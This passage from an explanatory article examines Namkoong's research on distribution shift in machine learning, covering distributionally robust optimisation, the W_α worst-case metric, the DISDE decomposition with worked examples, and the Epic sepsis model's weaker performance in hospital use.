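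Fine-tuning helped most where the Y|X shift was strongest. On the insurance task, it improved performance by an average of 5.4 percentage points in the 500 worst pairs, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550. A few labelled examples from the target location can therefore help considerably, if they can be obtained.

### Evidence from other researchers

Doubts about DRO predate WhyShift. In their 2021 experiment on patient data, Pfohl and colleagues found that robust training brought no consistent benefit on tasks such as predicting death in hospital, long stays and readmission. They took the worst case over real, named groups, so an unrealistic ambiguity set cannot explain the result. They suggested collecting more data on the badly served groups, or less noisy data.

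In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others. They also showed that raising worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy. A model that flags 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones is 90% accurate in both groups, but about 84% of its alarms are false. A second model flags 14 ill patients and 10 healthy ones. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%, but most of its alarms are real. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

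The TableShift benchmark fits less well with Namkoong's findings. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift. They found a strong linear relationship between training and target accuracy, which suggests that picking the model with the best ordinary score is a decent strategy. Their results on DRO broadly agree with WhyShift's. Robust methods could narrow the gap between training and target accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on the training population.

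Namkoong responds to such results by arguing that existing benchmarks mostly contain X shifts. To check, Liu and colleagues took five popular tabular benchmarks, trained a model on the largest demographic group in each, and tested it on the smallest. In one, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They then calculated the model's "relative regret", the percentage by which its error rate exceeded that of the best model fitted to the smallest group itself. For example, an error rate of 12% where 10% is achievable gives a relative regret of 20%. The regret was small in all five benchmarks and generally larger in WhyShift's own settings.

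That supports the reply for those five benchmarks when split by sex and race, but it does not show that TableShift's different shifts are mostly X shifts. Gardner and colleagues found that the gap between training and target accuracy was closely related to changes in how common each outcome was, which either kind of shift can cause. For now, the safest reading is that training accuracy is a good guide under some tabular shifts but not others, and that nobody can tell which from the training data alone.

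Later work has mostly supported Namkoong's explanation. *When Shift Happens* (2026) also starts from the finding that ordinary training can match or beat methods designed for distribution shift, and attributes it to hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. But *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 commentary in *Information Systems Research*, still recommends DRO when nobody has seen the shift yet. Its example is a large US online shop whose model for predicting which customers would leave did much worse on people who joined after a marketing campaign. The shop found out months later, once the true outcomes were known. Until then it had no labelled data on these new customers, so it could neither fine-tune the model nor diagnose the failure.

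### Building the set from observed shifts

Namkoong responds to the weak results by proposing to change how researchers choose ambiguity sets. In the usual approach, which he calls "deductive", a researcher assumes a mathematically convenient set and derives a training method from it. He wants an "inductive" approach, in which the researcher first studies how populations have actually differed and builds the set from that.

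In one of Namkoong's examples, a model predicts income across different age groups. The researchers ranked the variables by how much they differed between age groups and let only the top few vary. They then measured accuracy in the worst age group. In another example, a model trained in Nebraska is used to predict public insurance coverage in Louisiana. The link between income and coverage changes most between the two states, so the set of possible shifts allows for changes in that link.

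In both cases, performance varied a lot with the choice of variables. This is good evidence that the choice matters, but weaker evidence that a developer can get it right in advance, because the researchers could see how the groups or states differed before they built the set. A developer who knows only about past shifts has to assume that the next one will be similar, and a developer who already has labelled target data may do better by training on it.

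Namkoong still says DRO algorithms are useful in one case, when a real shift can be modelled succinctly, and he gives fairness across demographic groups as an example. Fairness was also the original use in 2018, and the example fits the low regret between demographic groups in the older benchmarks. The hospital results suggest that gains are far from guaranteed even for this use.

Namkoong still works on the method. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, presents an open-source Python library that combines 14 formulations of DRO with 9 types of model, for a total of 79 methods. It runs from 10 to more than 1,000 times faster than baseline implementations. Some of its features reflect the WhyShift findings. Users can restrict the set of distributions to X shifts or to Y|X shifts, train tree-based models, and load the WhyShift and TableShift data. For linear models, they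 can also generate the worst-case distribution and check whether it resembles data from a real place.

The library's developers attribute DRO's limited adoption to a lack of practical software. Namkoong's experiments suggest another reason, which is that DRO often doesn't help.

### What W_α can miss

These results are about training, so they do not refute worst-case evaluation. DRO can fail because of the neural networks being trained or poorly chosen settings, but neither affects whether W_α correctly measures a finished model's loss. W_α is also informative without a future shift, because the people in the worst subpopulation are already in the data and the model already performs badly for them.

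W_α can mislead an evaluator who uses it to forecast performance elsewhere. Because it only reweights the existing data, it covers changes in the mix but not changes in how outcomes depend on Z. If Z records only whether someone has a degree, W_α for the degree model is at most 20%, however small α is. In the population where degrees pay less, the model's error rate is 40%. A certificate of robustness from the training data would have been correct about every subpopulation it covered, but it would not have predicted this higher error rate.

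W_α did identify the model that later held up best on satellite images. Liu and colleagues expect Y|X shifts to be rare in that kind of data, so this success may not carry over to census or hospital records.

An evaluator could also let outcomes vary by including them in Z, but then the worst case again becomes a collection of the model's mistakes. A better option is to add the missing variable. Suppose degrees pay less in the target population because many graduates there are not fluent in the language employers use. If the training data include some such graduates and record their fluency, the evaluator can put fluency in Z even though the model never uses it. These graduates then form a subpopulation with a high expected loss, and W_α rises at small values of α. The apparent Y|X shift can now be treated as a change in the mix of subpopulations. But the evaluator has to know to add fluency,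 and cannot learn this from W_α alone.

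## Finding out why performance fell

A developer whose model has failed somewhere can look for the missing variable by comparing data from there with data from where the model worked. Namkoong argues that developers should do this before attempting a fix, because different shifts need different remedies. If the new population simply has more old people, reweighting the existing data may be enough. If people of the same age now have different outcomes, reweighting will do little, and the developer needs new labels or new variables. The developer cannot tell these cases apart from a single score, because either could cause a fall in accuracy from 70% to 61% or a rise in worst-case loss.

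### The sepsis model

Namkoong's teaching example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems built it on data from about 400,000 patients at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It did much worse in use than Epic had claimed. In *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*, a tutorial that Namkoong co-presented, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) suggest that differences in patients' ages, or in something unrecorded such as genetics, may explain why.

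The claim about performance is right. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random guessing would give 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

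However, one slide in the tutorial wrongly puts the share of sepsis patients the model missed, among those who did not get antibiotics in time, at 93%. The model caught 183 such patients, which is 7% of all the sepsis patients, not of this group. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 who did not. The model therefore still missed about 684 of the 867 patients in this group, or 79%.

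The tutorial also leaves out what was probably the main cause. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the definition of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Much of the apparent drop thus came from measuring a different outcome, and Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

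Other causes contributed. The model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its predictions had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a follow-up at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

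In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one clinical definition of sepsis at four health systems. The original model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences in definition cannot explain all of the variation. Epic's second version, which each system tuned on its own past patients, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. That version also uses a different algorithm, and nobody in the study ran it untuned, so the gain from local tuning is unknown.

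This arguably makes the sepsis example stronger for Namkoong than the version in his slides. A developer who saw only the 0.63 and trained a more robust model on the same billing codes would not have fixed the main problem.

### How DISDE splits a drop

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced DISDE, the method behind the WhyShift percentages. *Operations Research* has since published the paper.

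Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on people with inputs x in the training population, and let R_Q(x) be its expected loss on people with the same inputs in the target population. Replacing R_P with R_Q while keeping the mix of inputs fixed would isolate Y|X shift, and changing the mix while keeping the losses fixed would isolate X shift.

But the two losses can be compared only on inputs that occur in both populations. If everyone in the training data is 25 or younger, there is no training loss for a 60-year-old, and nobody can tell from the data whether 60-year-olds have become harder to predict. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. If p and q are the densities of an input in the training and target populations, its density in S is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is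 small whenever either p or q is small. If the two populations have the same distribution of inputs, S is identical to it.

The path from training to target then has three steps, and the changes in loss add up to the whole drop.

- X shift from training to shared, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is large if the inputs common to both populations were already hard for the model. Reweighting the training data to resemble the target, or another method of domain adaptation, may help.
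- Y|X shift, E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], is large if the same inputs now lead to higher losses. The developer may need labels from the target population or additional variables.
- X shift from shared to target, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in training. The suggested remedy is to collect and label more of them.

S is a mathematical construction, so nobody can sample from it directly. Cai and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, whether a person comes from the training or the target data. If the two samples are the same size, the predicted probability of "target" estimates q/(p + q). Weighting each training example by this probability, and rescaling, makes the training data resemble S. Target examples are weighted by the probability of "training", p/(p + q), instead. If the samples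 differ in size, a standard correction adjusts the probabilities.

These weights stay between 0 and 1 before rescaling. Reweighting the training data to match the target fully would require weights of q/p, which become very large for inputs that are rare in training, so a few people could determine the result.

### A worked example

Suppose young people make up 90% of the training population and half of the target population. The model's loss rises from 0.10 in training to 0.15 in the target for young people, and from 0.30 to 0.35 for old people.

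For young people, pq/(p + q) is 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.321. For old people it is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.083. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a shared population that is 79.4% young and 20.6% old.

| Population | Young | Old | Average loss, training losses | Average loss, target losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 10% | 0.120 | |
| Shared | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| Target | 50% | 50% | | 0.250 |

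The average loss rises by 0.130. About 0.021 of this comes from the X shift between the training and shared distributions, 0.050 from the Y|X shift, and 0.059 from the X shift between the shared and target distributions.

The Y|X part is easy to interpret here, because everyone's loss rose by 0.05. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two X parts is more arbitrary. Old people are scarce in the training data but not absent, so a developer with a large dataset might try reweighting before paying for new data.

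The Y|X part also depends on S when groups change by different amounts. Suppose the loss stays at 0.10 for young people but rises from 0.30 to 0.50 for old people. The average loss now rises by 0.18. DISDE attributes only 0.041 of this, or 23%, to Y|X shift because S contains few old people. Measured over the target population, the same change would account for 0.10, or 56%. If only the loss for young people had changed, DISDE would have attributed a larger share to Y|X shift than the target-based calculation. Cai and colleagues found that other formulas for S led to similar conclusions, but those formulas also favour inputs common to both populations. The WhyShift percentages depend on S in the same way.

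### What the diagnosis led to

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from US census data whether someone has a job. They knew in advance what caused each drop in accuracy. The middle columns show lost accuracy in percentage points.

| Training → target | X shift, training to shared | Y\|X shift | X shift, shared to target | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
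| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight | 69% → 80% |

The Maryland model originally had 70% accuracy in West Virginia. Its inputs left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, which affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different job prospects in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training on Maryland data.

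This is good evidence for Namkoong's main claim. The Maryland drop and the drop in the last row are similar in size, at 8.4 and 7.5 points, but the first needed a new variable and the second needed new weights on old data. The evidence would be stronger if the wrong remedy had also failed in each case. DISDE pointed to a Y|X shift in Maryland but did not identify education as the variable to add, so an analyst would have to think of that.

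The last row doesn't fit the list of remedies well. Its largest part is X shift from shared to target, which should call for new data, yet reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the training data already included people of all ages and the training-to-shared part was larger than in the row above. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the data as well as the size of each part, so DISDE mostly narrows down the options.

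### Why a domain adaptation method did not help

DISDE can also explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. They compared standard training with DANN, a domain adaptation method that trains a neural network to represent images so that training and target images are hard to tell apart. DANN did no better than standard training on the target images.

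For this test they replaced the raw inputs with each network's own internal features. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift, training to shared | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Change in outcomes given the features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Feature shift, shared to target | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN cut the part of the drop due to feature shift from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But in making the two sets of images look alike, it seems to have discarded information that the network needed to label them. Suppose large flat roofs mostly belong to warehouses in one region and to schools in another. A network that erases the differences between the regions will give both buildings the same features, and no classifier using those features can get both right. The total drop hardly changed, so an overall score would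 have shown that DANN failed, but not that it had reduced one part of the drop while the rest grew.

### Averages again, and Puerto Rico

DISDE's three parts are averages, so they can hide problems, which is Namkoong's objection to ordinary test scores. If the loss rises by 0.10 for half the shared population and falls by 0.10 for the other half, the Y|X part is zero, and a developer could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

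The tutorial describes a tool for identifying the affected people. It constructs a shared population, fits one model of the outcome to the training data and another to the target data, and then fits a simple decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The tree's branches show which kinds of people have the largest differences.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the income model they trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. The tree picked out occupations that depend on language. English dominates in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, so the same language skills differ in value between the two. When they added language variables to the California data, the model performed better in Puerto Rico.

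Puerto Rico is a more convincing case than Maryland because nobody had removed the variable on purpose. But a person still had to connect a list of occupations with language, and the census had to have recorded language.

### Limits, and the contrast with W_α

DISDE needs enough labelled data from the target population to estimate the losses, though this can be too little to train a new model. In the Maryland case, the standard error of the Y|X part was about one point, so an estimate of one or two points could easily have been noise.

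The split also depends on which variables the data contain, because adding a missing one can turn a Y|X shift into an X shift, as with fluency in the degree model. Changing how the outcome is defined, as might happen with sepsis, would also show up as a Y|X shift even if the patients were identical.

The shared population is easy to describe when it is a mix that is 79% young, but hard to describe when it is a weighting over hundreds of image features. If the two populations have no inputs in common, the method fails. Liu and colleagues call the distinction between X and Y|X shift "a bare minimum" in the tutorial and want diagnoses that point more directly to a remedy.

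W_α needs no target data, so a developer can use it before deployment, but it does not explain a failure that has already happened. The two methods cannot be combined directly, because DISDE decomposes an average loss and, as Cai and colleagues note, does not apply to a worst-subgroup loss. A model with a low W_α still needs monitoring after deployment, because W_α can miss a Y|X shift.

### Choosing what to learn next

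Since 2023, Namkoong has put more emphasis on understanding the data before choosing an algorithm, in both the tutorial and his 2025 course. In one tutorial example, an algorithm divided farm data into two groups with different relationships between climate and crop yield. The groups largely matched rice and wheat, which suggested training a separate model for each crop. Using DRO would instead have meant training one model to perform tolerably on both.

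Labels are often the expensive part of a diagnosis. Namkoong co-wrote *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which grew out of a 2024 NeurIPS paper and addresses which cases to label when estimating a model's performance or a treatment's effect. Suppose half the target population is old, but the evaluator has labels for 900 young people and only 20 old ones. If the error rate is around 20% in both groups, the standard error of the overall estimate is about 4.5 percentage points. Another 100 labels split evenly between the groups would reduce it to 2.5 points, while using all 100 on old people would reduce it to 1.9.

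Real inputs rarely fall into two neat groups, and each batch of labels changes what is worth labelling next. The framework therefore treats the choice of batches as a planning problem, where the goal is to minimise the uncertainty left at the end. It estimates the current uncertainty, selects a batch, and updates the estimate when the labels arrive. In experiments on real and synthetic data, planning just one batch ahead substantially outperformed common rules of thumb.

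By autumn 2025 Namkoong had broadened the subject to AI agents. In a seminar abstract for Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, he argues that agents need to understand their own uncertainty and gather information to reduce it. In his approach, a model generates possible future outcomes one at a time, each conditional on those before it. For a student taking an adaptive test, the model could generate many possible sets of answers to the remaining questions. If the resulting scores vary widely, the model is uncertain about the student's ability, and it can choose the next question to narrow the range.

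The abstract does not mention worst-case evaluation. Namkoong was still working on robustness in 2025, the date of both the DRO library and the latest revision of WhyShift. But the agent work starts with the problem of deciding what to find out next, rather than estimating how badly a model could do on the worst group. Y|X shift can still cause errors in this approach. A model trained on past students may generate very similar futures for a new student who differs from them in some unrecorded way, and those futures could all be wrong.
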